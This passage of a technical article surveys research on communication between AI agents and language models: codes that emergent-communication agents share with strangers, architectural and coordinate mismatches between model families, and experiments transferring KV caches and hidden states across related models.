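Strangers that can set up a code when they meet don't need to arrive with the same one. Cope and Schoots distinguish codes that agents establish within an episode (one complete game) from codes stored in the agents' weights, which stay fixed between episodes. In their game, agents could use either kind. A teacher agent and a student agent first saw three items one at a time, and the teacher sent a symbol with each. Then only the teacher saw one of the items. It sent a symbol, and the student had to name the item.

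A student that used the demonstration could have understood any competent teacher. The agents that averaged 39% with strangers had not learned to use it, because their fixed codes already worked perfectly in training.

Cope and Schoots tried two ways to make fixed codes fail during training. Channel permutation randomly relabels the symbols at the start of each episode, and the student receives everything the teacher sends under the new labels. Message mutation replaces individual messages with random symbols, and the teacher has to keep track of what the student received. In tests with strangers, where the channel worked normally, agents trained with permutation averaged 96% over 30 pairings. Agents trained with 30% of messages mutated averaged 98%, but over only six pairings.

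Too much mutation reduced accuracy with strangers. It dropped to 49% when the system replaced every message in training, because the teachers never learned to choose a different symbol for each item. Agents trained with permutation had a different weakness, in that their teachers kept using a fixed code and only the students learned to adapt. They could still communicate with strangers, because a student that adapts can follow a teacher that doesn't.

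Full permutation is a form of other-play, which could only produce guessing in the plain referential game, but it works here because the demonstration gives both agents something to refer to. The stranger therefore has to see the same items at the same time, use the same set of symbols and go through a demonstration before the real message. The demonstration is short with three items, but a code with thousands of meanings would need a far longer one unless its symbols combined in regular ways. All the agents had the same kind of recurrent network, so the experiment doesn't show whether a student could learn from a teacher built differently. Cope and Schoots warn that their methods may be difficult to apply to an arbitrary channel.

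### Training in larger groups

An agent that has to communicate with many partners can't rely on the quirks of one, but its code may still fail with strangers. By the n! argument, a hundred agents that share one code for four items could have settled on any of 24 codes, and another hundred may settle on a different one. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents in Hanabi and did not get high cross-play scores.

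Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, obtained a much better result with messages that can look like what they refer to. Each sender saw an image and drew a sketch of 20 straight strokes. The receiver then chose among ten images, one from each class, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The correct choice was a different image of the same class as the sender's. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST or small photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. For each group size, Kim trained 16 groups separately, stopped training each group when its members reached a set accuracy with one another, and then paired senders and receivers from different groups.

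| Images | Agents per group | Accuracy within the group | Accuracy with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 95% | 22.9% |
| MNIST | 256 | 95% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 60% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 60% | 46.0% |

The gains do not simply reflect greater skill in the larger groups, because training stopped at the same accuracy within each group. Bigger networks don't explain them either, since making the sender, the receiver or both more than four times as large had no consistent effect. Groups needed variety among both senders and receivers, as accuracy with strangers rose much more slowly when many senders shared one receiver or many receivers shared one sender.

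To find out what the groups were converging on, Kim trained separate networks, with no receiver, to draw sketches that resembled the images as closely as possible. Larger groups produced sketches closer to these reference drawings. Agents whose sketches were closer did better with strangers, and the correlations between distance and success ranged from −0.50 to −0.74. This fits the idea that partners with different quirks have little in common except how the image looks, so a sketch that has to work for all of them will tend to resemble it. The resemblance is limited, however, and people still find the sketches highly abstract.

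Sketches thus give agents a reason to prefer some codes to others, which arbitrary symbols do not. The experiment is good evidence that larger groups make agents act on that preference when the medium provides a reason for it. It is not evidence that larger groups would help with arbitrary symbols, and two 2022 studies that other researchers in the field cite found no special benefit from population training alone in large-scale tests. The strangers in the experiment also used the same convolutional network design, trained on the same images, drew with the same kind of strokes and came from groups of the same size.

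### Strangers with a different design

Most cross-play tests pair agents that differ only in their random starting point, so the agents are still fairly similar. Hu and colleagues went somewhat further in Hanabi by testing four variants of one network, which differed in the number of layers and in whether a shortcut connection bypassed some of them. Under other-play without the extra task, the simplest variant coordinated almost perfectly across separate runs, but scores dropped as the networks became more complicated.

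Their tests with people suggest that agreement between similar agents can be misleading. A self-play agent from earlier work scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in the random seed, but averaged 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club. The same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by other-play and the extra task, so their level of play does not fully explain the low score.

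Agents may also differ in how they were trained. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) paired agents trained by different methods, and agents from separate runs of the same method, in two small games. Its contrastive method did better than the others when paired agents came from separate runs, but the paper describes its cross-play results as far from optimal.

Large differences in design matter much less when agents train together. In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (2026), the sender gets a sound, such as a dog barking, and the receiver has to find the matching picture. Although the two agents take different kinds of input, they are not strangers, because they develop their code in joint training.

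Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough test of different architectures in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*. They fixed the weights of seven image-recognition networks, four convolutional and three transformers, and gave each small trainable layers for sending and receiving a vector of 16 or 64 numbers. The receiver had to pick the sender's image out of 64. With 64-number vectors, pairs with the same recognition network averaged 98.6% accuracy and pairs with different ones 99.2%. When all seven trained as a group, they developed a single code that averaged 98.2% over every combination of sender and receiver. How similarly two networks represented images before this training had no significant relation to how well they communicated afterwards.

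Mahaut and colleagues then added a newcomer with a different recognition network to agents that already shared a code. They froze the existing agents and trained only the newcomer's communication layers. With 64-number messages, the newcomer reached at least 90% in every run, and did so faster than the whole group could have developed a new code. Newcomers built on four other architectures passed 95% within the first round of training. So networks with different architectures can share a code, but every newcomer had to learn it by playing with agents that already used it.

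The shared codes were also less reliable outside the images used for training. On unfamiliar categories of object, pairs with the same recognition network still scored 94.8%, pairs with different networks 82.2%, and the group of seven 72.2%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small, blurry photographs, the averages were 80.5%, 25.8% and 27.8%, with large differences between pairs. Pairs with different networks can therefore do as well as pairs with identical ones on familiar images but much worse on unfamiliar ones.

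## What mismatches when one family's internal state is placed in another?

The image networks in those experiments could share a code because each had small layers that learned it. A language model that receives raw hidden states or cache entries from another family has no such layers. During training, it processed only states that it had computed itself, and another family's states differ from those in several ways. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* that Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 differ in depth, width, attention layout and cache structure. A mismatch in format usually stops the computation with an error, but a mismatch in what the numbers mean is harder to notice because the computation runs normally and gives a wrong answer.

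### Width, depth and attention heads

A hidden state from LLaMA-3.2-3B has 3,072 numbers and one from Qwen3-4B has 2,560. Qwen3-4B can't add the longer vector to its own hidden states or multiply it by its weight matrices, which accept exactly 2,560 numbers. Cutting off the last 512 numbers would discard an arbitrary sixth of the vector, because the order of the numbers has no meaning.

Models also differ in depth. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and Qwen3 8B has 36. A KV cache from Llama 3 would therefore leave four of Qwen3's layers with nothing. One answer is to pair layers at the same relative depth. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, supply the receiver's layer l, counting from zero, from the sender's layer

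round(l × L_S / L_R),

where L_S and L_R are the numbers of layers in the sender and the receiver. Layer 18 of Qwen3 8B would then get its message from layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, and four of the sender's layers would serve twice. The rule assumes that two models do similar work at the same fraction of their depth, which training doesn't guarantee.

Each attention layer has several parallel heads, each with its own short queries, keys and values. In many current models, a group of query heads shares one set of keys and values, called a KV head. Two caches can differ in the number of KV heads per layer and in the length of each head's vectors. Even if both match, the order of the heads is arbitrary. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) proves that reordering a model's heads along with their weights leaves its output unchanged, so head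 3 in one model has no particular relation to head 3 in another.

### Where tokens end and how position enters the keys

Suppose the sender's tokenizer splits "Acropolis" into "Ac", "rop" and "olis", and the receiver's splits it into "Acro" and "polis". The sender's tokens end after two, five and nine letters, and the receiver's after four and nine. A hidden state depends only on the text up to the end of its token, so the sender's state at "rop" covers the first five letters of the word, and no receiver state covers the same five. Only the last tokens end at the same letter. Chen and colleagues compare caches from models with different tokenizers only at positions where tokens end at the same character in both.

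The two models also count positions differently. Everything after "Acropolis" comes one position later in the sender than in the receiver. This affects the keys, because Llama and Qwen models use rotary position encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating its queries and keys. The model splits each key into pairs of numbers and turns every pair through an angle. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives the angle for pair j at position m as mθ_j, with

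θ_j = 10000^(−2(j−1)/d),

where d is the length of the key. The first pair turns by one radian per token and later pairs turn more slowly. If R_m stands for the whole set of rotations at position m, the score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is

(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_(n−m) k),

which depends on how far apart the tokens are but not on where they stand in the text.

A cached key therefore combines a token's content with its position, in a way that depends on the model's rotation rates. With 128 numbers per key, the formula turns the 33rd pair by 0.01 radians per token. If another model used 1,000,000 in place of 10,000, its 33rd pair would turn by 0.001 radians per token. At token 500, the first model's pair has turned by 5 radians, which the second model's pair would reach only at token 5,000. The first pair turns at the same rate in both models and would still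 match token 500, so different parts of the same key would correspond to different positions in the second model.

This mismatch is reversible. Anyone who knows the key's position and the rotation rates can undo the rotation. Chen and colleagues' translator does this before applying the receiver's own rotation. Values need no such correction, because the model doesn't rotate them.

### A few very large numbers

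In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few numbers in many models' hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,000, while the median is about 0.2. The large numbers are always in the same two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They barely change with the input, but setting four of them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their usual values made no difference.

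A few huge entries in the hidden state at one token position seem to act as built-in constants. Each layer first normalises the hidden state by dividing it by its overall size. The huge entries dominate that size, so the layer receives almost the same vector at that position whatever the text is. Later tokens then attend heavily to that position, which adds a nearly fixed amount to their own states.

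Models differ in where these constants appear. LLaMA2-13B, from the same family as LLaMA2-7B, has them in coordinates 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has them at the first punctuation mark, or at the special start-of-sequence marker if the text begins with one. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that their magnitude also varies with architecture and grows with model size in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families.

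Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the large numbers also appear and disappear at different depths. They counted the two stages of a layer separately, so the table converts their counts into whole layers.

| Model | Layers | Layers that add the large numbers | Layers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39 and 40 |
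| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |

Pairing layers by relative depth would not align these stages. The first token in Llama 2 7B already has its large numbers after five layers, while Qwen3 8B adds them only in its seventh layer.

Some models hardly need their massive activations, the unusually large numbers in their internal states. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set these numbers to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. LLaMA-3.2-3B's perplexity rose from 7.3 to about 18,400 on one collection of articles, but Gemma-3-12B's rose only from 5.49 to 5.52. OLMo-2-7B had no numbers large enough to count as massive activations.

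For a receiver that does depend on them, overwriting the first token's state can be disastrous. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that replacing it with a state from another model disrupted attention for the rest of the output, and so placed the message at the last token of the prompt. A receiver that keeps its own first state loses almost none of the message, because attention only reaches backwards and the sender's first state therefore can't contain information about later text.

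### Equal shapes, different coordinates

Messages between two models can fail even when the models match in everything described so far, including where their large numbers occur, because the models may use different coordinates for the same content. Chen and colleagues give this as the reason why matching shapes are not enough.

A layer multiplies the hidden state h by a weight matrix W. Take any invertible matrix R, replace h by Rh, and replace W by WR⁻¹. The result is

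(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh,

so the next step of the computation gets exactly the same numbers as before. The model's output is also the same. Training rewards only the output, so it doesn't determine which version the model ends up with. As with the 24 equally good codes in the referential game, chance decides.

An internal state of two numbers is enough to show the effect. Model A represents "yes" as (1, 0) and "no" as (0, 1). Its output layer uses the first number as the score for "yes" and the second as the score for "no". Model B is the same model with its axes rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). B therefore represents "yes" as (0, 1) and "no" as (−1, 0), and its output layer uses the second number as the score for "yes" and minus the first number as the score for "no". The two models give the same answer to every question, but B cannot use A's vectors.

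| Vector placed in B | B's score for "yes" | B's score for "no" | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's own "yes", (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B's own "no", (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | No |
| A's "yes", (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| A's "no", (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | Yes |

A's "no" is the same vector as B's "yes", so B answers "yes" when A sends "no". B also answers "yes" when A sends "yes", but only because "no" scores −1 and "yes" scores 0. In both cases "yes" scores 1 higher than "no", which softmax turns into a 73% probability of "yes", so B's answer no longer depends on A's message. A test in which the right answer was always "yes" would not detect this failure.

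The vector still contains the information, however. Rotating A's vectors by 90 degrees before placing them in B restores every answer, and two matched examples, one "yes" and one "no", are enough to find the rotation.

The more important of Liu's two conditions for sharing embeddings is that the models use the same embedding table, because the table fixes the coordinates. The other is a compatible embedding dimension, which Liu describes as enough in principle, but in the example the dimensions match and the message still fails.

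The problem is just as severe in a full-size model. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) reordered the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B and flipped some of their signs, adjusting the weights so that the model's output stayed the same. It then transferred an adapter, a small set of weight changes that the original model had learned for classifying film reviews. The adapter scored 94.5% in the original model and 94.4% in the altered one when both the order and the signs were converted. When only the order was converted, it scored 52.3%, no better than the model without the adapter. This test used an adapter rather than a message, but both depend on the same coordinates.

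### The same freedom inside attention

A similar calculation applies to the KV cache. Attention uses a key k only through its score with a query q, which is kᵀq. If every key is multiplied by an invertible matrix M and every query by the inverse transpose of M, the score becomes

(Mk)ᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀq = kᵀMᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀq = kᵀq,

which is the original score. For example, the key (2, 1) and the query (3, 4) have a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Doubling the first number of the key and halving that of the query gives (4, 1) and (1.5, 4), which also score 10. But if the new key goes into a model that still has the old query, the score is 16. The receiver then gives that token too much attention, and nothing in the cache indicates an error.

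Values have the same freedom. If one matrix multiplies all of a head's values, the output weights that follow can cancel it by including its inverse. *WUSH-KV* (Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues, 2026) uses both freedoms to compress caches, converting keys and values into coordinates that lose less when stored in a few bits. Wang and Wang calculate that such freedoms give a transformer with 110 million parameters more than 1.1 million independent ways to change its weights without changing its output.

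### What normalisation and rotary encoding leave free

A transformer's architecture allows only some changes of coordinates in its hidden states. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides each hidden state by its root-mean-square size and multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain. A matrix that stretches some directions more than others changes the vector's size, so applying it before the division gives a different result from applying it after. A rotation preserves the size, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that it can be applied before or after RMSNorm with the same result exactly when all coordinates share the same gain. The same rotation has to apply at every layer, since each layer adds its result to the same running vector.

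Sweeney shows that when each coordinate has a different gain, only reordering and sign flips work. That still leaves 4! × 2⁴ = 384 versions of a hidden state with four coordinates. Folding the gains into the next weight matrix makes any rotation work again. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which rules out flipping only some of the signs. The 90-degree turn in the example swaps two coordinates and flips one sign, so it works with RMSNorm but not with LayerNorm.

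Rotary encoding restricts the keys much more, because a matrix applied to them has to give the same result before or after the rotation, at every position. According to Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues, such a matrix can only rotate and uniformly scale each pair of numbers. For a key with 128 numbers, this leaves 64 angles and 64 scales to choose, instead of the 16,384 entries of a full matrix. Some models also normalise their queries and keys, which in general leaves only a sign flip for each pair.

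| Vector | Conditions | Changes that leave the model's output the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | No normalisation | Any invertible matrix |
| Hidden state | RMSNorm, gains folded into the next weights | Any rotation or reflection |
| Hidden state | RMSNorm, separate gains | Reordering, flipping individual signs |
| Hidden state | LayerNorm, separate gains | Reordering, flipping all signs together |
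| Key | No rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix |
| Key | Rotary encoding | Turning and scaling each pair |
| Key | Rotary encoding, normalised queries and keys | Flipping the sign of each pair |
| Value | With or without rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix |

Query heads that share a KV head must also share its matrix, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out for rotations of the values.

Sweeney tested the hidden-state rules on seven models by applying random changes that the rules allow. The models' output scores moved by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. When he flipped individual signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the scores moved by as much as 105.8.

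These restrictions do not make two families' keys match. They limit how one model can change its coordinates and still compute the same thing, but two families compute different things to begin with. Even the smallest change the restrictions still allow can ruin a message, because flipping the sign of one pair in a key reverses that pair's contribution to every score.

### What a fitted map cannot restore

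A single map fitted to matched examples could translate everything between two models that differed only in their coordinates. But separately trained models may also differ in their features, meaning the distinctions that their states express and their later layers use, and no map can fully correct that difference.

The receiver may lack a feature that the sender has. Suppose model A gains a third answer, "unsure", with its own coordinate, while B still has only "yes" and "no". A map can send "unsure" to some point in B's two-number space, but B's weights can only process that point as a combination of "yes" and "no".

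The sender may also lack a feature that the receiver needs. Suppose B's states distinguish Athens in Greece from Athens in Georgia, while A's state h is the same for both texts, x₁ and x₂. Then for any map f,

if h(x₁) = h(x₂), then f(h(x₁)) = f(h(x₂)),

and B gets the same message in both cases. This applies to a large neural network as much as to a simple rotation.

In real cases, A's state at "Athens" may contain a faint trace of which Athens the text means, or its cache may preserve that information at another word. A powerful translator could then work out which Athens is meant, but it would be supplying a distinction that A hadn't made. Whether a mismatch can be removed therefore depends partly on how much of the sender's state the message includes and how much the translator infers.

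Sweeney's comparisons show that separately trained models are not just relabelled copies of each other. He compared Qwen2 with Qwen2.5, and an older version of TinyLlama with a newer one. Each pair had hidden states of the same width, so he could look for the reordering and sign flips that best turned one model's states into the other's. On new text, this mapping did worse than predicting each coordinate's average value, and only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable partner. Models fine-tuned from the same base, however, mostly kept their coordinates. This is good evidence against simple relabelling, even within one developer's line. It is weaker evidence of missing features, because the search would also fail if the models differed by a rotation that mixes many coordinates.

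Cárdenas Piepereit used a more flexible map, a small neural network trained to convert middle-layer states. For three pairs drawn from Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, the converted state was closest to the correct one of 20 candidates in 45% to 50% of cases, against 5% by chance, so the maps captured some correspondence in all three pairs. But placing the converted states in the receiver moved its output towards the right question in only one pair, in 23% of 30 trials compared with none for a mismatched message. In the other two pairs, the receiver may have lacked the relevant features, or the map may have been too inaccurate. The study is too small to tell which.

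## Do latent messages work between models of the same family?

Pairs of models from one family are a useful comparison because their shared design removes several of these mismatches. The models usually share a tokenizer, so they split text at the same points. They also normalise their states in the same way, and often have the same number of KV heads per layer, with vectors of the same length. If a message still fails, the likely causes are differences in depth, width, coordinates and features. The table orders same-family pairs roughly by how closely related they are.

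| Sender and receiver | What they share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Everything | Nothing |
| Fine-tuned versions of one base | Architecture, tokenizer, starting weights | Whatever fine-tuning changed |
| Different sizes of one generation | Tokenizer, general design, much of the data | Width, depth, all the weights |
| Successive generations | A developer, perhaps some data | Anything, including the architecture |

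A transfer between copies of the same model can be exact. In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) saved the full internal state of two Qwen3.5 models after a prompt and restored each state in the model it came from. The restored models produced exactly the same scores as before. But the computation has to run in the same way. When Villani fed a model 1,024 tokens in eight chunks instead of all at once, its output scores changed by up to 0.125.

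### Fine-tuned versions of one base

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *DroidSpeak*, tested eight pairs of models with a common base, in which the receiver was better than the sender at the task. When they copied the sender's whole KV cache into the receiver, the receiver usually did better than the sender alone, but much worse than it normally does. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the receiver lost more than half of its score in most pairs.

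Copying the cache of a few layers caused most of the damage. When the experimenters copied one layer's cache at a time and let the receiver compute the rest, copying reduced the score by more than 10% for only 11% of layers on average. These sensitive layers differed between model pairs but hardly changed with the input. The DroidSpeak system therefore recomputes them and copies the others.

Recomputing layer 16 requires every token's hidden state at the input to that layer. The receiver doesn't have these states because it skipped the earlier layers, so DroidSpeak takes them from the sender. They are slightly wrong for the receiver, and each insertion adds an error that carries into later layers. If the sensitive layers are 16–18, 20 and 25–27, it is better to recompute all of 16–27 as one block than to recompute the three groups separately, because one block needs only one insertion. The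 method fits no parameters, but it uses 50 example texts to search for the best block. DroidSpeak processed prompts 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast as a receiver working from text, with little loss of quality.

The receiver's layers can continue from the sender's raw hidden states, which is consistent with Sweeney's finding that models fine-tuned from one base mostly keep the same coordinates.

A model and its updated version can belong to the same family. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) studied four updates that left architecture and size unchanged. They gave the newer model the older model's cache of a long list of key-value pairs and asked it for the value of one key. The table gives percentage accuracy on 192 questions per length. The last column shows how many of the newer model's correct answers became wrong when it used the older model's cache.

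| Update | Own cache, 512 tokens | Older cache, 512 tokens | Own cache, 32K tokens | Older cache, 32K tokens | Correct answers lost, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 → GLM-5.3 | 98.4 | 99.5 | 86.5 | 90.6 | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash → Flash-1017 | 100 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash → Flash-0731 | 95.3 | 99.0 | 25.5 | 31.3 | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B → Instruct-2507 | 87.5 | 80.2 | 55.2 | 13.0 | 78.3% |

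The older DeepSeek-V4-Flash is better at this task than its successor, which probably explains why its cache helped. At 32K, the older cache corrected 24 wrong answers but changed 13 of the 49 right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 11.

A cache also carries over how the sender processed the instructions. DeepSeek's base model, which has had no training in following instructions, restated the question when it used its own cache and got nothing right. With the cache from the instruction-trained version, it answered 91% of questions correctly at 2,000 tokens.

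Tao and colleagues suggest that larger models with stronger retrieval tolerate an older cache better. But the four updates also differ in how far training moved the weights, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size. On HotpotQA, the DeepSeek-V4-Flash update lost only 3 points out of 69, far less than most of the DroidSpeak pairs, so the loss can evidently be small or large even when models share a base.

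### Copying between different sizes

Two sizes of one generation have different weight matrices throughout, but their caches can have the same shape. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B both have 36 layers with eight KV heads of 128 numbers each. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-0.6B have the same heads in 28 layers. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, used these pairs to test CacheFuse, which mixes the two caches number by number:

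fused cache = θ × sender's cache + (1 − θ) × receiver's cache.

The method uses the same θ for every layer and requires no training. Setting θ to 1 replaces the receiver's entire cache, which directly tests whether one model can use another's raw cache values. The results below are percentage accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test where guessing scores about 25%.

| Sender → receiver | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Receiver with sender's cache only | Best mixture |
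|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B → 4B | 91.2 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| 4B → 8B | 87.0 | 91.2 | 39.2 | 91.7 |
| 1.7B → 0.6B | 73.9 | 52.7 | 24.4 | 61.1 |
| 0.6B → 1.7B | 52.7 | 73.9 | 23.7 | 74.7 |

The 4B model lost only a few points when it used the 8B model's raw cache, which is surprising because the cache should have been useless to it if coordinates were entirely a matter of chance. Something in Qwen's training must have brought the two models' coordinates close together. It did not do the same for the smaller pair, where replacement reduced accuracy to guessing. Khare describes the 4B-to-8B direction as close to chance, which is too harsh, since it reached 54.6% on OpenBookQA, a four-option test where guessing would score about 25%.

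The mixtures are weaker evidence of communication. Both models read the whole question, so the sender's cache gives the receiver no facts it lacked, and the method resembles averaging the two models' answers. Khare reports that the fused 4B model beats even the 8B model, but that result uses the θ that scored best on the test questions. On the two tests where Khare also chose θ from separate training questions, the fused model equalled the 8B model on ARC-Challenge and scored 84.4% against its 85.0% on OpenBookQA, though it still clearly beat the 4B model alone.

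### Fitting a linear map

When two models differ in depth, a plain copy leaves some layers without a match. In *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026) instead found the k sender layers whose keys and values best predicted those of each receiver layer, and joined their vectors into one input. They then fitted separate maps for the keys and values of every KV head, and replaced the sender's rotation of the keys with the receiver's, as Chen and colleagues' translator does.

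The fit is ridge regression, which has an exact formula and needs no gradual training:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

Each row of X holds the sender's numbers for one token, and the same row of Y holds the receiver's numbers for that token, with the averages subtracted from both. The small constant λ keeps the solution stable when the inputs are correlated. About 128,000 tokens of educational web text were enough.

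With Qwen3-14B as the sender and Qwen3-32B as the receiver, the best single sender layer explained 56% of the variation in the receiver's keys and 32% in its values. Eight sender layers together explained 79% of the variation in keys and 65% in values. The larger model's layers therefore draw on content that the smaller model spreads over several layers, which is a reason to doubt any rule that pairs layers one to one by relative depth.

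Heo and colleagues report that in four of six pairs, the receiver retained 73% to 98% of its normal accuracy, averaged over five tests. Part of that comes from guessing, because a receiver that guesses on a two-option test still retains a large share of its score. The table therefore includes their figure with chance set to zero. It also shows results for GSM8K, the only one of the five tests that required the receiver to write out its reasoning.

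| Sender → receiver | Accuracy retained | Retained above chance | GSM8K, sender alone | GSM8K, receiver alone | GSM8K, receiver with mapped cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 98% | 96% | 95.0 | 95.2 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3 8B → 32B | 88% | 81% | 91.7 | 95.2 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 73% | 63% | 56.1 | 81.1 | 14.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B → 8B | 76% | 66% | 81.1 | 84.4 | 30.9 |
| Ministral 3 3B → 14B | 44% | 15% | 81.1 | 88.0 | 2.8 |
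| Ministral 3 8B → 14B | 42% | 11% | 84.4 | 88.0 | 1.4 |

The sender's own score is the more demanding standard, since a user could have kept using the smaller model. All six handovers scored below the sender on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The four better pairs beat the sender on ARC-Challenge and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage. The method is 2.7 to 25 times as fast as processing the text again, but on reasoning tasks only the closest Qwen3 pair nearly preserved accuracy.

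For the two failed Ministral pairs, Heo and colleagues replaced the linear map with a small neural network for each head. Accuracy retained on HellaSwag rose from 59% to 96% for the 8B-to-14B pair and from 68% to 92% for the other, so the sender's cache contained usable information that the linear map had missed. But HellaSwag can be insensitive to flaws in the transfer. When they deliberately left out the receiver's rotation in the best Qwen3 pair, HellaSwag fell by only 5 points, while MMLU fell from 78% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The neural network's success on HellaSwag is therefore weak evidence that it would improve results on MMLU or GSM8K.

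A fitted map can also do worse than a plain copy. Tao and colleagues adapted this method to the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash update, and at 512,000 tokens the fitted map scored 40%, while the unmodified cache scored 61%. Where two models already share coordinates, the right map changes almost nothing, so fitting one may mainly add errors. In the DeepSeek-V4-Flash update, the map helped at 32,000 tokens but hurt at 16,000.

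### Handing over recurrent memory

Some newer models keep only part of their memory in a KV cache. In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, 8 of the 32 layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 have a recurrent memory, a set of matrices whose size stays fixed however long the text is. For each token, the layer computes a key k and a value v and updates each matrix S:

S_new = αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ.

The factor α makes old content fade. The bracketed term is the difference between the value to be stored and the value the faded memory returns for that key, and β sets how much of this difference the layer writes. These layers also keep a short buffer of recent inputs. Both models have memories of the same shape, although their hidden states differ in size (2,560 and 4,096 numbers).

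Villani ran the 4B model on 4,096 tokens, installed the resulting state in the 9B model, and measured the 9B model's average log-loss on the next part of the text. Log-loss is lower when the model gives the actual next word a higher probability. In a trial on 64 books, translating only the attention cache removed little of the loss caused by having no context, because three-quarters of the layers still had empty memories. A second trial tested combinations of copying and fitted maps on 64 web documents.

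| What predicted the continuation | Loss above the 9B model's own |
|---|---|
| 9B, attention cache mapped, recurrent state copied, small trained correction | 0.076 |
| 9B, attention cache mapped, recurrent state copied | 0.105 |
| 4B, continuing by itself | 0.129 |
| 9B, everything mapped | 0.134 |
| 9B, everything copied | 0.165 |
| 9B, no context | 0.929 |
| 9B, corrected state from a different document | 1.265 |

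Copying everything, without any fitting, preserved about 82% of the benefit the 9B model gets from reading the text. Copying the state from a different document did worse than copying no state, so the receiver was using the content of the message. Mapping the attention cache helped, but mapping the recurrent state made predictions worse, even though the mapped matrices were numerically closer to the 9B model's own. Heo and colleagues similarly found that how closely a map reproduced the receiver's cache did not predict how well the receiver performed. This is presumably because an error matters only in directions that attention uses.

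The best version's extra loss exceeded 0.05, the threshold Villani set for near-normal performance. The test was also easier than generating text freely, because the 9B model received the true text after every prediction, so its errors could not build up.

### What has to be shared

Among related models, successive generations differ the most, and a shared name does little to guarantee compatibility. A cache from Qwen3-4B doesn't even fit Qwen3.5-4B, which keeps a cache in far fewer layers and has four KV heads of 256 numbers each. By the definition used here, the two belong to different families. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 do have matching shapes, but Sweeney found almost no stable correspondence between their individual coordinates.

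A shared architecture lets one model copy another's cache, but doesn't ensure that the copy is useful. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-0.6B have the same tokenizer and caches of the same shape, yet neither could use the other's cache. Shared training data doesn't seem to be enough either, if Heo and colleagues are right that models in a family have much of it in common. The small agents that invented codes also had the same design and played the same game, but they still failed to communicate with agents they hadn't trained with.

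Latent messages have worked best between models that started from the same weights. The updates to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show that a cache can survive further training almost intact, and subliminal learning is also strongest between models with the same starting weights. Shared ancestry isn't always enough, though, because the linear map between Mistral's 8B and 14B models failed. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral made the 14B by cutting down a 24B model, and the 8B by cutting down an early version of the 14B. After each cut, it trained the smaller model to match the outputs of the same 24B teacher. The 8B and 14B also share a cache format. However, Mistral removed whole layers, retrained each model at length and then trained it separately to reason, any of which could have made their caches differ.

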